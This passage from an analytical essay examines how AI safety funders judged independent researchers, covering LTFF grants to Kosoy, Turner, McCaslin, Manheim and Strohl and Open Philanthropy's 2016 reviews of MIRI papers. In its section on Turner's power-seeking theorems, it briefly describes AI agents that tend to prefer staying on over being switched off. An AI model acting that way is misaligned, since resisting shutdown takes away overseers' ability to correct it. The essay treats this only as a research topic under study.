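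Habryka didn't say whether anyone had, or whether MIRI's decision influenced his own. Researchers at MIRI had already given Kosoy strongly positive references in 2020. If the same people later advised MIRI to fund her and were also among the referees for the renewal, the LTFF could have counted one opinion three times. Like Wentworth's referees, the MIRI researchers also shared an outlook on which problems mattered. Co-funders can also reassure each other, each taking the other's interest as a sign that somebody has looked closely. The LTFF could have asked MIRI who had read which parts of the work and what they had checked.

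The case for sharing the cost also depends on what MIRI would have done alone. If Kosoy's full stipend depended on both funders, the LTFF got two years of research for half the price, which makes a grant easier to justify even when the evaluator is unsure of its value. If MIRI would have paid the full amount anyway, the LTFF's $100,000 mainly freed $100,000 for MIRI to spend on something else. Habryka didn't say which was the case.

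In her Manifund request, Kosoy reported that she and Appel's group had spent about $400,000 in the past year, with money from five sources. Two of them, the LTFF and MIRI, still paid her personally. The others were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the British government's research agency ARIA, and a donor lottery, in which many people pool their donations and one winner decides where the money goes. This is broader support than two funders with overlapping advisers. But a lottery winner with no training in learning theory would have faced Habryka's problem with even less help, and might reasonably have taken the LTFF's earlier grants as a sign that the work was good.

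## Alexander Turner: renewing work the evaluator doubted

Habryka evaluated Alexander Turner's research for four years and explained his reasons in four payout reports, so readers can follow how his opinion changed. He understood this work much better than Kosoy's, but he doubted that it was heading in a useful direction.

Turner was less isolated than Wentworth or Kosoy. For much of the period he was a doctoral student at Oregon State University with an adviser, Prasad Tadepalli, and the two papers he discussed on AXRP in September 2021 had five co-authors between them. When he first applied to the LTFF, he was supporting himself as a teaching assistant and wanted one or more terms free for research.

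| Year | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $30,000 | A thesis on AI systems that limit their own impact and accept correction |
| 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power |
| 2021 | $30,000 | Formalizing how to avoid side effects |
| 2022 | $31,500 | A supplement to a year's research fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley |
| 2023 | $115,411 | Work on steering vectors by a team that Turner led |
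| 2023 | $220,000 | A year's stipend for shard theory and the study of how trained agents work inside |

When Habryka wrote about the last grant, it had been approved but the fund had not yet paid it. The total including that grant is $456,911.

An impact measure is a formula for how much an AI system's actions change the world. Designers can use it to penalise drastic actions. Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for changing its ability to achieve a range of other, randomly generated goals.

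His power-seeking theorems show that in many simple models of decision-making, keeping options open is the best strategy for most goals. For example, suppose being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves a choice of three others. If an agent ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a three-in-four chance that its favourite requires staying on.

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, describes people and trained AI systems as having many goals that become active in different situations. Steering vectors are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it runs. Turner's team could make a language model's output more positive by adding the difference between its activity on "Love" and on "Hate". So by 2023 the fund was paying Turner for experimental research as well as theory.

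### A first grant on other people's judgement

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), Habryka praised Turner for reading and publicly reviewing many mathematics textbooks, asking for feedback early, and starting on important problems long before he had finished studying. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and other researchers had told him the same. He worried that a grant might draw attention away from better approaches and spread philosophical assumptions he found dubious.

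But some researchers whose judgement Habryka trusted were excited about the work. He wrote that without their endorsement he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not such a large one. Funders seldom say so plainly what decided a grant, but Habryka didn't explain why the enthusiasts outweighed the doubters or say how many there were of each. A fund that backs long shots has good reason to listen to enthusiasts, though almost any research direction has a few.

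In the same round, another manager, Alex Zhu, recommended $30,000 each for three other independent theorists and wrote that MIRI researchers would assess the theorists' work. Habryka announced no such arrangement for Turner.

Turner replied publicly in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. He quoted Habryka's doubt, listed every reason for it he could think of in five minutes, and asked other researchers for theirs. He said he wouldn't argue the other side there.

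Several answers were about the messiness of the real world. Any action moves air molecules, changes future weather and eventually affects which people are born, so a formula that counts every change would make every action look drastic. A formula that counts only the changes people care about needs information about human values, and one respondent suspected that anyone with that information wouldn't need the impact measure. Researchers had so far tried the idea only in tiny grid worlds, and another respondent proposed trying it in something larger, such as Atari games.

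Turner later tested his measure in a larger and more chaotic simulated game, where it worked well. That answered the request for a harder test, but not the objection about air molecules. At each renewal, a funder with this list of objections could have asked which ones Turner had dealt with. Habryka doesn't refer to the list in his later explanations.

### More open, then little further investigation

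The second grant dates from January 2020, but Habryka's reasons first appeared in the Long-Term Future Fund's report *September 2020* (2020). He had followed Turner's work closely and was happy with its quality. He was still sceptical about impact measures, but "substantially more open to interesting insights" from studying them. He was also more confident that Turner saw the philosophical problems and could work around them. Several people had told him that Turner's research had influenced their thinking.

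Habryka gave particular credit to the effort Turner put into explaining his ideas, especially in *Reframing Impact*, a series of forum posts. He also argued that pursuing a promising approach that many people doubt is usually more valuable than pursuing one that everyone knows to be good, because someone else will probably pursue the popular one anyway.

In the same report, Habryka renewed a grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and could cite apparent growth in Miles's average audience from about 20,000 views to more than 100,000. He had no comparable number for Turner. The main new evidence was that he and other researchers had changed their minds, for which readers had to take his word.

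Around this time, Turner wrote that he broadly agreed with the pessimism about using impact measures in practice. He disagreed only about the value of the research, which kept giving him surprising results. So he and his evaluator agreed more than the 2019 report suggests.

EA Funds reported that Habryka investigated little further for the third grant because the case was very similar to the previous two applications, which he had examined in much more detail. Several more researchers had told him they found the work valuable, and Turner had helped other promising people get started in the field. Habryka quoted his two earlier explanations at length and wrote that his views had not changed much since September.

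This saved time that the fund badly needed. But Turner was now asking for money to continue, and perhaps finish, formalizing an approach that Habryka had doubted from the start, so it was a good time to ask whether he should move on. Turner later wrote in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022) that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier than I did". He had stayed because the problems were familiar and had clear boundaries, and because proving new theorems felt good whether or not they were useful. He was still proud of attainable utility preservation, but called it "pointless for AGI alignment".

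Turner realised only in the spring of 2022 that he had been choosing comfortable problems, so he could not have reported it in a 2021 progress update, even an honest one. His university supervision hadn't stopped him from choosing them. Daniel Filan had given him good advice in 2019, suggesting that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem and how its parts fit together. The idea made Turner uncomfortable, and he told himself that he should read more papers first. A funder could have asked for such a picture in a renewal application, which would have been harder to put off than a friend's suggestion.

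### Rewarding work that proves the funder partly wrong

In 2023 Habryka still doubted Turner's choice of direction. In the payout report by Bergal and colleagues, he wrote that he disagreed "pretty strongly" with most of it, and that neither the power-seeking work nor shard theory had excited him much. Even so, he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the LTFF had made in recent years.

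Habryka explained that Turner had found more of interest than expected in an approach Habryka had often thought would be fruitless. He argued that it is more important to encourage work that shows a funder was at least partly wrong about a direction than work whose effects the funder was already fairly sure of.

There is a good argument for this principle. Suppose a manager supports a research direction only if she gives it at least a 20% chance of being useful. A paper that raises her estimate for one direction from 10% to 25% changes what she will fund, while an equally good paper that raises her estimate for another from 80% to 90% changes none of her decisions. The principle also gives researchers a reason to work on what they believe in instead of guessing what the manager likes. Under Hubinger's tenure argument, researchers would have that freedom too, but only if the manager already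 admires their past work.

However, under this principle, funders reward research for what they learn from it, which is only part of its value. The paper that moved the manager from 80% to 90% may have solved a problem that everyone agrees is important. The reward also depends on what the manager already believed. Someone who had always liked impact measures would have learned less from Turner's papers than Habryka did, and under this principle should have been less eager to fund more of them.

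Negative results also fare badly. If Turner had shown in 2020 that impact measures could never work, he would have saved other researchers a lot of time but mostly confirmed what Habryka already thought. A theorist who knows the evaluator is sceptical therefore has an incentive to emphasise whatever looks promising.

An update can surprise a sceptic only if the sceptic understands the work well enough to see that an expectation was wrong. Habryka had a definite opinion about impact measures, and Turner wrote explanations that he could follow. Kosoy's main research could hardly surprise Habryka in the same way, because he couldn't follow it. So the rule favours people who explain themselves well to the particular manager reading their application. Habryka also credited Turner with useful contributions to private conversations, which a theorist outside Habryka's social circle would have had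 fewer chances to make.

Turner surprised another researcher as well as Habryka. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* reports that this researcher, who studied the work for a month and talked to Turner, had assumed impact measures were the main achievement but found the power-seeking results more exciting. In the first three reports, Habryka had also cited other researchers' favourable opinions. In 2023 he cited none and relied on his own judgement, which he had had four years to form.

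It is harder to tell what Habryka learned. He wrote that he would have liked to explain how Turner's research had changed his mind, but lacked the space and time. In 2019 he had predicted little concrete progress on core alignment problems, and in his later explanations he never claimed that impact measures had brought any. He seems to have been wrong about how much there was to learn from them. Turner eventually came to roughly the same view of their practical value that Habryka had held at the start.

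Habryka's high opinion in 2023 may also have come partly from the experiments. He described steering vectors as an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted the field to do much more of this kind of work. A grantmaker can judge a demonstration like that more easily than a theory, which makes this case weaker evidence about how theorists win over doubters.

Readers of the 2023 report could easily miss how the grants began. Habryka's list of Turner's past grants starts in 2020, and he wrote that only the first grant on it had a public explanation, although he had also published reasons in 2019 and 2021. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*, a short summary of the $220,000 grant, leaves out the evaluator's disagreement with the research direction. It cites Turner's track record, his mentoring of promising researchers and his earning power in the private sector, and lists one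 paper as the outcome so far.

### Theorems that readers took too far

Habryka deeply regretted the power-seeking work's "overly academic/formal presentation", which he thought had led people to overestimate the strength of the results. He had often seen this in academic papers whose authors partly wanted to make the field look legitimate. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 report, he wrote that several researchers had told him that during peer review they had to cut their papers' most important contributions to alignment, or add confusing material such as simulations with obvious outcomes.

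Turner's theorem concerns agents that choose perfectly and have goals drawn at random, whereas a real AI system's behaviour depends on its training. Someone could therefore overread the example of the four outcomes by concluding that a real system has a 75% chance of resisting being switched off. One critic complained that readers needed to understand about twenty definitions, each building on others, to see what the theorems proved. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to using such theorems, including Turner's, as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

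Turner came to share much of this concern. In October 2024 he wrote that he felt conflicted about the papers because they treat the reward an AI system receives in training as if it were the system's goal. He sometimes fantasised about retracting the best-known one, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, so that it would stop potentially misleading people about what trained systems are likely to do. In his 2022 retrospective, he had described feeling insecure about his credentials when he entered the field, setting out to become respected, and worrying that someone would harshly criticise his posts if he left any gap.

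The formal style had benefits too. A researcher who had also worked on impact measures wrote in reply to the retrospective that a formal conference paper was a much better reference for machine learning researchers than older, informal arguments. The researcher had often recommended Turner's paper to colleagues at the AI company DeepMind.

For a grantmaker, the paper shows how misleading a visible artifact can be. Turner's thesis contained 281 theorems, and by the end of his doctorate two of his papers had earned spotlights at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A manager who relied on such signs would have rated this work far above a series of blog posts. But in 2020 Habryka had praised the blog posts in particular, because they were easy to understand.

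### Paying people who have little supervision

Habryka gave his warning about applicants who hope for little supervision while explaining Turner's $220,000 grant, but he didn't suggest that it applied to Turner. Advisers, co-authors and team members had seen Turner at work for years.

In the same passage, Habryka wrote that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and other costs that employers usually pay. This partly offsets the fund's usual 30% discount on industry pay. If he applied both adjustments, the stipend would be 84 to 98% of an industry salary, and $220,000 would correspond to a job paying roughly $224,000 to $262,000. Bergal and colleagues don't include the actual calculation. After paying those extra costs, the grantee would still be worse off than in industry.

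A discount like this mainly deters people who could earn the full salary elsewhere and want the money. It does little to deter people who couldn't get the industry job, or who would gladly give up 30% of their pay for an undemanding year. Habryka recognised that it may also drive away good researchers with better-paid alternatives. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a large source of funding, he wondered whether the fund should accept losing some of them and pay everyone less, but he had not made up his mind.

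Lower pay also doesn't help a manager at renewal tell a theorist who worked hard on a difficult problem from one who did little work. Turner's adviser and co-authors could have told a manager how hard he worked, but a theorist who works alone has no one who can do that.

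## McCaslin, Manheim and Strohl: private drafts, public writing and references

The LTFF's managers gave some of their most general advice about working alone when they explained why they funded three people working outside alignment theory. Tegan McCaslin researched how to forecast how fast AI will progress. David Manheim worked on policy and on how the arguments about AI risk fit together. Logan Strohl was developing a method for thinking about confusing questions, which the fund hoped alignment researchers would use. Like alignment theorists, all three had projects without obvious milestones, and the fund paid each of them more than once.

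### McCaslin's drafts

McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, when the Long-Term Future Fund gave her $30,000 in March 2019. Habryka recommended the grant so that she could look for the right position without rushing into a job for the income. He had read a little of her work and liked it, but wrote that this was not his reason for recommending the grant. If she came back in six months for money to do solo research, he planned to spend much more time reading her work and asking how she had chosen her questions.

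McCaslin applied again about eight months later, and Habryka recommended $40,000. She had worked with researchers he trusted, and the fund had received enough positive testimonials to make him comfortable with the grant. She had also sent the fund early drafts from two projects, one comparing evolution with deep learning and one on forecasting technology more than ten years ahead. Habryka thought both were promising and expected her to publish the first soon. He didn't say whether he had asked the questions he had planned to ask, but all his explanations in that round were short because the fund managers had run out of time.

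A private draft is better evidence than a stated insight, because the manager can read the argument and look for mistakes. But nobody else can check the manager's reading. If Habryka had overrated the comparison with evolution, a biologist who might have corrected him would probably never have seen the draft. A draft also doesn't show that the researcher finishes work.

In the same round, Habryka renewed a $20,000 grant to the fiction writer Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, again partly because of drafts. He added that she should probably look for other funding afterwards, since he hoped her book would be far enough along by then for outsiders to judge. A similar approach would make sense for theorists. Drafts could be enough for a first renewal, but people outside the fund should have something to read by the second.

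McCaslin's third grant, in 2021, was for $80,401. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, wrote in the EA Funds report that he supported it mainly because of what she had produced with the first two. He named a finished report on bird and primate brains, which he had already read, and a draft comparing evolution with deep learning, which he skimmed. The draft was apparently the one Habryka, sixteen months earlier, had expected her to publish soon.

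The finished report seems to be AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019). Birds and primates arrange their neurons very differently, so if both arrangements work equally well, there may be many ways to build an intelligent system once it is large enough. In *Primates vs birds*, McCaslin (2019) explained that a bird can fit more neurons into its brain than a monkey whose brain is four times the size, so she compared species with similar numbers of neurons. In her survey, 83 people read anonymised descriptions of how four animals behave in the wild. One parrot and one monkey had about 1.5 billion neurons each, and the other two had about twice as many. Participants judged the pair with more neurons to be more intelligent overall, mainly because those animals use tools, but they didn't rate either birds or primates higher as a group.

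Eth thought McCaslin's questions were ambitious and that academics would neglect them as too speculative. He found her methods mostly reasonable, but said both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions. Four animals is a small sample. A manager could make this useful assessment because the report used ordinary language and its main limitation was easy to see.

However, AI Impacts published the report on 11 February 2019, more than five weeks before McCaslin's first LTFF grant. If Eth meant this report, he credited the grants with work that she had published before receiving them. In that case, after $70,000 of funding, neither of the two main outputs he named was both new and finished. The drafts did come from the grant period, and she may have used the fund's money to improve the report, since its page was last updated in May 2020. A progress update that dated each output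 would have shown which work came before the grants.

### The dangers of working alone

Because this was McCaslin's third grant for independent research, Eth also discussed the dangers of working independently for a long time. He hoped the discussion would help other independent researchers too.

Eth worried most that a researcher could lose touch with the field's real concerns and produce work of almost no value. He saw no sign of this in McCaslin's case and credited her judgement. In her case, he was more concerned that independent researchers get little feedback on their projects or their skills. They also have no organisation whose members will naturally read and share their work, and Eth thought McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved.

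He suggested that McCaslin address the lack of feedback and attention by posting more of her unfinished work in public, for example on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community. She had shown some of it to senior researchers.

This helps only if people respond. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), Habryka discussed the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers try out research. Everyone at the second camp had produced something others could inspect, such as a paper or a code repository, which he considered a very good sign. But as far as he could tell, no alignment researcher had commented on any of it, perhaps because most of it took a long time to read. Difficult theory has the same problem. If a theorist posts twenty pages of new notation and nobody responds, neither the theorist nor a funder can tell whether the work is wrong, unimportant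 or just too much effort to read.

Posting might also help researchers avoid losing touch with the field, though Eth didn't suggest it for that purpose. If experts keep ignoring short, easy-to-follow posts, the researcher has some reason to doubt that the topic matters to those experts.

Gleave relied more on supervision. He had a fairly high bar for long independent research. Shimi, who received $60,000 in 2021, met it because he had a PhD, spoke with Hubinger for an hour each week and wanted to join an organisation. Gleave thought the weekly conversations provided accountability and an independent perspective. The pandemic had made it difficult for Shimi to find a position, so the fund would support him while he looked.

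Shimi was a theorist, unlike McCaslin, Manheim and Strohl. He planned to formalise what it means for a system to pursue goals, known as goal-directedness. Gleave doubted that anyone would find a definition everybody accepted, but he expected the attempts to expose hidden assumptions and lead to a clearer classification of the kinds of goal-directedness. It helps for a manager to write this down before the work starts, because at renewal Shimi could have shown that he had done what the fund hoped for even if he hadn't found the definition.

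Gleave also needed some evidence that Shimi was good at this work. Shimi's earlier papers were in distributed computing and had only six citations, and Gleave didn't know that field well enough to judge them himself. He relied mainly on Shimi's recent posts about AI, and particularly liked a literature review on goal-directedness. So public writing gave the manager work he could assess, even in a case that depended heavily on mentoring.

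Thomas Larsen shared Gleave's preference for organisations. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he recommended $50,000 for Joseph Bloom's independent experiments on how AI models work internally. He also encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations, because he thought people are generally more productive there. But those jobs were so competitive that Bloom might not get one, and in that case Larsen thought it would be great to pay him to work independently.

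McCaslin's first grant was also meant to support her until she found the right place. Two years later she was still independent, and although Eth was sceptical that this was best for her, he didn't mention any plan for her to join an organisation. Under Gleave's approach, that would have been a central question at renewal.

A theorist can also get feedback through supervision, without publishing. In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel $30,000 for roughly a year and a half of mathematical research on self-reference. He was to stay in regular contact with MIRI researchers, reporting his progress and getting their feedback. They could understand work that most forum readers couldn't, although, like Wentworth's referees, they came from one school of thought.

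The main drawback is the time it takes the mentor. An hour a week is about fifty hours a year, roughly four times what the LTFF's staff could spend on an average grant. Experts have limited free time, so the fund couldn't have required every independent theorist to have a mentor.

### Manheim's public record

Manheim received $30,000 in August 2019 for two or three months of work on how companies and governments affect the risks from advanced AI. Habryka wasn't excited about the project and doubted the quality of much academic work on international relations. But he trusted Manheim's judgement about what to work on and told him he could choose whatever projects he thought best.

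Habryka based this trust partly on Manheim's record of finding important ideas and working on them, his paper with Scott Garrabrant and reports that he was a good mentor. Another major factor was that Manheim explained his thinking openly online, where others could engage with it. Without that public writing, Habryka would probably not have recommended the grant, and he would be "fairly hesitant" to recommend another if Manheim suddenly stopped taking part in public discussion.

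Habryka especially cared about openness in Manheim's case because some of Manheim's earlier work concerned biological risks, where researchers often kept their reasoning secret for fear of spreading dangerous information. He worried that people in such a field could all come to believe something because everyone else did, without anyone checking the original argument. He felt unable to defer to experts whose reasoning neither he nor others could evaluate.

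In 2021 Habryka recommended $80,000 for a larger project, in which Manheim and other researchers would map the main uncertainties about AI risk, publish them in a series of posts and ask experts for their views. He found the plan vague, especially for such a large team. His best guess was that the project would give some promising people more time to think. He repeated his earlier reasons for trusting Manheim and wrote that he had received no evidence against them since, but he named no result from the first project.

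This was a low bar for renewal. Manheim didn't have to show that the first project had succeeded, as long as nothing had damaged Habryka's trust in him. Public writing therefore mattered a lot, because it gave Habryka a continuing sample of Manheim's judgement, as Kosoy's comments did of hers. It also let other people point out mistakes Habryka might have missed.

Posting becomes less informative, though, once a manager says that someone could lose a grant by staying silent, because a researcher with nothing to report then has a reason to post anyway. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper was about this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to do well on it. A researcher who is absorbed in a difficult proof, or who thinks an idea is too dangerous to publish, may look the same from outside as one who has stopped working. Habryka said only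 that he would be hesitant, so he could still have asked for an explanation. Asking would be the right response, provided the manager then looks at some of the unpublished work.

### What Strohl published

Strohl, who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, received $80,000 in 2021. Strohl's method, called naturalism, involves observing something patiently and directly before trying to explain it. EA Funds published Habryka's reasons for the grant. He thought that most people who tried to work on alignment struggled to make progress because the problems were so large and poorly defined. He thought Strohl's project would very likely achieve little but had some chance of helping many future researchers.

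Only the first post of a planned series had appeared by then. Habryka had worked a little with Strohl and found many of Strohl's blog posts valuable. The fund also received a substantial number of very positive references, some from people who had taken part in the early stages of the programme. These participants could say whether the method had helped them, but people who volunteer for a programme like this are more likely than most to enjoy it.

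Habryka treated public writing as very important for Manheim, but he didn't ask Strohl for more of it. He thought it mattered more for Strohl to test the ideas on real problems, and he approved of Strohl's plan to work closely with a few researchers and to favour practical situations over long theoretical posts. In his experience, armchair theories about how to think were usually hard to use, although he made a partial exception for those combined with mathematics.

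The fund awarded Strohl another $80,000 in May 2022. Strohl had published much more by then. *Investigating Fabrication*, a demonstration of the method, came out in November 2021, and LessWrong's *Naturalism* index lists an eight-part introduction from 13 to 24 February 2022 that takes about forty minutes to read. Bergal and colleagues list the grant in one line, so outsiders can't tell whether the managers relied on these posts, new references or the same hopes as before.

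The practical instructions came almost a year after the second grant. In *The Nuts and Bolts of Naturalism*, Strohl describes this second series as a step-by-step guide, whereas the first was about the worldview behind the method. Its eight new posts appeared in April and May 2023. A third series, showing the method in use, began in February 2024. A funder following the series would see that Strohl kept producing work and moved from general ideas towards something people could try. Habryka's main reason for the first grant was that the method might help alignment researchers make more progress, but the posts don't show whether it did. Strohl later called the method's usefulness for alignment research an intuition, and expected any final guide to concentrate on rationality.

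### Posting before an idea is ready

Strohl's introduction also shows the pressure to publish. Strohl wrote it mostly for personal use and doubted that it was worth much on its own, but published it because funders' patience has limits, which gave the fund something to read sooner. Strohl also thought it would have been better to begin with concrete examples but wasn't yet able to write that way, so readers got the most abstract part first.

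Publication still brought useful criticism. Friends had read drafts and made the series clearer, but many public readers were confused by the word "naturalism", which philosophers use for the view that nothing supernatural exists. Strohl came to think the name was a poor choice and considered changing it. An author's friends can easily miss a problem like this because they already know what the author means. A theorist's close colleagues might similarly understand a definition that outsiders would misread.

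Writing for the public also takes time. Suppose a theorist on $80,000 a year spends one week of every month turning notes into posts. That uses about $18,500 of research time a year, not much less than the roughly $21,600 a detailed expert review might cost. The comparison slightly understates the value of posting, because writing often helps people find gaps in their own arguments and the posts may be useful to many readers. But if hardly anyone can follow the posts, the fund would probably learn more by paying for the review.

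A funder can also make part of a grant depend on a private report. In 2021 a committee that included EA Funds' director split a $106,000 grant into two equal parts for Josh Jacobson, who was researching ways to improve people's safety and productivity. The LTFF was to pay half of each part, and Jacobson would get the second only if his progress report after six months was satisfactory. A theorist could meet such a condition without posting half-finished ideas, but a manager who couldn't follow the work would still need someone else to judge the report.

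## Other funders: commissioned reviews, several recommenders and public updates

When a manager can't follow a theorist's work, the funder can commission experts to check it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, did this in 2016 before deciding how much to give MIRI. MIRI had several researchers and a budget of about $2 million a year, so it was more secure than a solo theorist. But its funder faced the same difficulty as the LTFF, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the research. The reviewed work included a draft by Kosoy and papers by Garrabrant and Demski, who later vouched for Wentworth.

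### How Open Philanthropy set up the reviews

MIRI picked five results from the previous eighteen months that it considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to better judge what one more new researcher would add. Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, which is the problem of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to settle. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. It seems reasonable to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about one tenth, even though a long enough calculation would show for certain which one is correct.

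Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers, and two of them read each paper. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, although its counts for the individual papers add up to only seven outside reviews. One paper got a single outside review because reviewers with the right background were hard to find. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed a presentation of it. Dewey spent about another 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda, about eight times what the LTFF's staff could spend on an average grant. Afterwards the staff and advisers met for a full day.

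The two groups of reviewers answered different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes the email in which Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained those questions. Outside reviewers had to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning under such limits. Beckstead left the question of whether the work made AI safer to the advisers, who also judged how much progress each paper made by MIRI's own standards. This separation avoids the problem with Wentworth's referees at MIRI, who had already decided that his subject mattered.

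Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers to estimate how many months a graduate student or an expert would need to get similar results. Someone who can't read the proofs can still understand such an estimate.

### Two experts on the same paper

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine of the reviews. Two of them, both by outside reviewers, are about "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays".

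The paper is about predicting the results of longer and longer computations, whose answers arrive later and later. If the answer to question n takes 2ⁿ steps to arrive, then by step 1,000 a forecaster has asked a thousand questions and seen nine answers, which may be too few to tell which of several experts to trust. The authors therefore assumed that one of the experts always makes the best possible prediction from the answers seen so far. They described an algorithm whose predictions eventually become as good as that expert's.

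| Question | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Had anyone studied this before? | Yes; listed nine works on delayed answers and said some already allowed unbounded delays | Knew of no other paper on unbounded delays |
| How long would someone else need? | A couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write a correct proof | A day or two for a competent graduate student |
| Are the proofs right? | No; found specific errors, probably fixable with considerable effort | Not convinced; found many arguments too loose to verify |
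| Will it lead to useful work? | Too early to tell | No |

Neither reviewer was impressed, so a funder who wanted only a verdict would have needed only one review. But the reviewers disagreed on a matter of fact, whether earlier research on the problem existed. If Open Philanthropy had hired only Reviewer 2, it would have believed that MIRI was the first to work on the problem.

The adviser whose review of the paper is public called its technical quality reasonable and did not report the errors that Reviewer 1 found. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, listed corrections to it that same year.

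These reviewers were qualified, had a list of precise questions and had agreed to read the paper carefully. A fund manager who asks one expert for a quick opinion will probably get less reliable answers. Letting reviewers talk to each other seems to help. After a discussion with the others, the same adviser added a reason why logical uncertainty might matter for safety that he had not appreciated when he first wrote his review.

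### Agreeing about the theorem and disagreeing about its value

The disagreement about another paper, "Inductive Coherence", was over what the mathematics was for. The paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that the probabilities gradually become consistent with the logical relations between the statements. An outside reviewer thought the theorems seemed correct but objected that the method was extremely slow. Its running time grows double-exponentially, roughly like 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ, which has more than 300 digits at n = 10.

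Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for a practical method. The existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed in any amount of time, so he saw a double-exponential running time as progress, mainly because it meant the method was computable. He and the reviewer agreed about the running time but drew opposite conclusions from it, because the reviewer wanted to help decision makers who have limited computing power and Soares wanted a theory of what good reasoning is.

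Two advisers reviewed a paper on proof-checking software that helps a program reason about proofs produced by a program much like itself. An outside reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work he knew of, but he rated it less promising than usual as safety research because he expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of formal proofs. The other adviser shared some of his scepticism but found the paper about as promising as other safety research he had seen.

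Open Philanthropy could learn from the outside reviews that this paper was difficult and well written, but not whether to pay for more papers like it. To decide that, it relied on the advisers' guesses about what AI systems would look like many years later.

### The verdict in 2016

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its theoretical agenda. It also thought the agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research it might fund, though it was much less sure of this. The advisers compared all the reviewed work to what an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years, and they thought a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. Gleave had the same worry about independent researchers, but MIRI's researchers had colleagues and an employer.

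Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work and had been thinking about these topics the longest. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better than the others. He might also have spent so long on these topics because he already found them promising, as MIRI's researchers presumably did.

Because of the verdict, Open Philanthropy decided against the larger grant it had considered, $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It still gave $500,000 because it doubted its own assessment and valued both MIRI's early writing about how to give AI systems the right goals and the people MIRI had drawn into the field. It also wanted to acknowledge the time that MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy wrote that a case could be made for any sum from nothing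 to $1.5 million a year, and that it chose the one that best signalled its attitude. The technical reviews had therefore narrowed the decision much less than the work put into them might suggest.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. Before the reviews began, Soares gave a 20% chance that outside reviewers would judge "Inductive Coherence" good and an 8% chance that they would judge "Asymptotic Convergence" good.

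Soares's warning that critics wouldn't understand deserves some suspicion, because a researcher can always say this in advance, but he also gave a specific reason for it. He considered the two papers a single result. "Inductive Coherence" showed how to respect logical relations, and "Asymptotic Convergence" showed how to learn from patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. MIRI was interested because the simplest methods for these two tasks didn't fit together. Outside reviewers judged the papers separately, so most of them probably never considered this mismatch. A theorist who sends a funder several artifacts might avoid this problem by explaining which ones belong together.

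### One favourable review in 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the previous rate. The decision came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected. The year before, it had planned to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years and wanted to see an easier-to-evaluate case for the research by then.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two reasons for the change. The first was that an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was unrelated to the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy had made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried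 less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach.

On balance, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now had a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It said that it would not generally make such a grant based on one review, and that MIRI's thoughtfulness, unusual perspective and history in the field also influenced its decision.

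Giving one enthusiast so much weight after so many lukewarm reviews can make sense if experts rarely praise this kind of work even when it is good, because praise is then much more informative than indifference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme has a 10% chance of being extremely valuable, and that an outstanding expert would praise it 8% of the time if it is and 2% of the time if it isn't. A favourable review then raises the chance from 10% to 31%, while an unimpressed one lowers it to a little over 9%.

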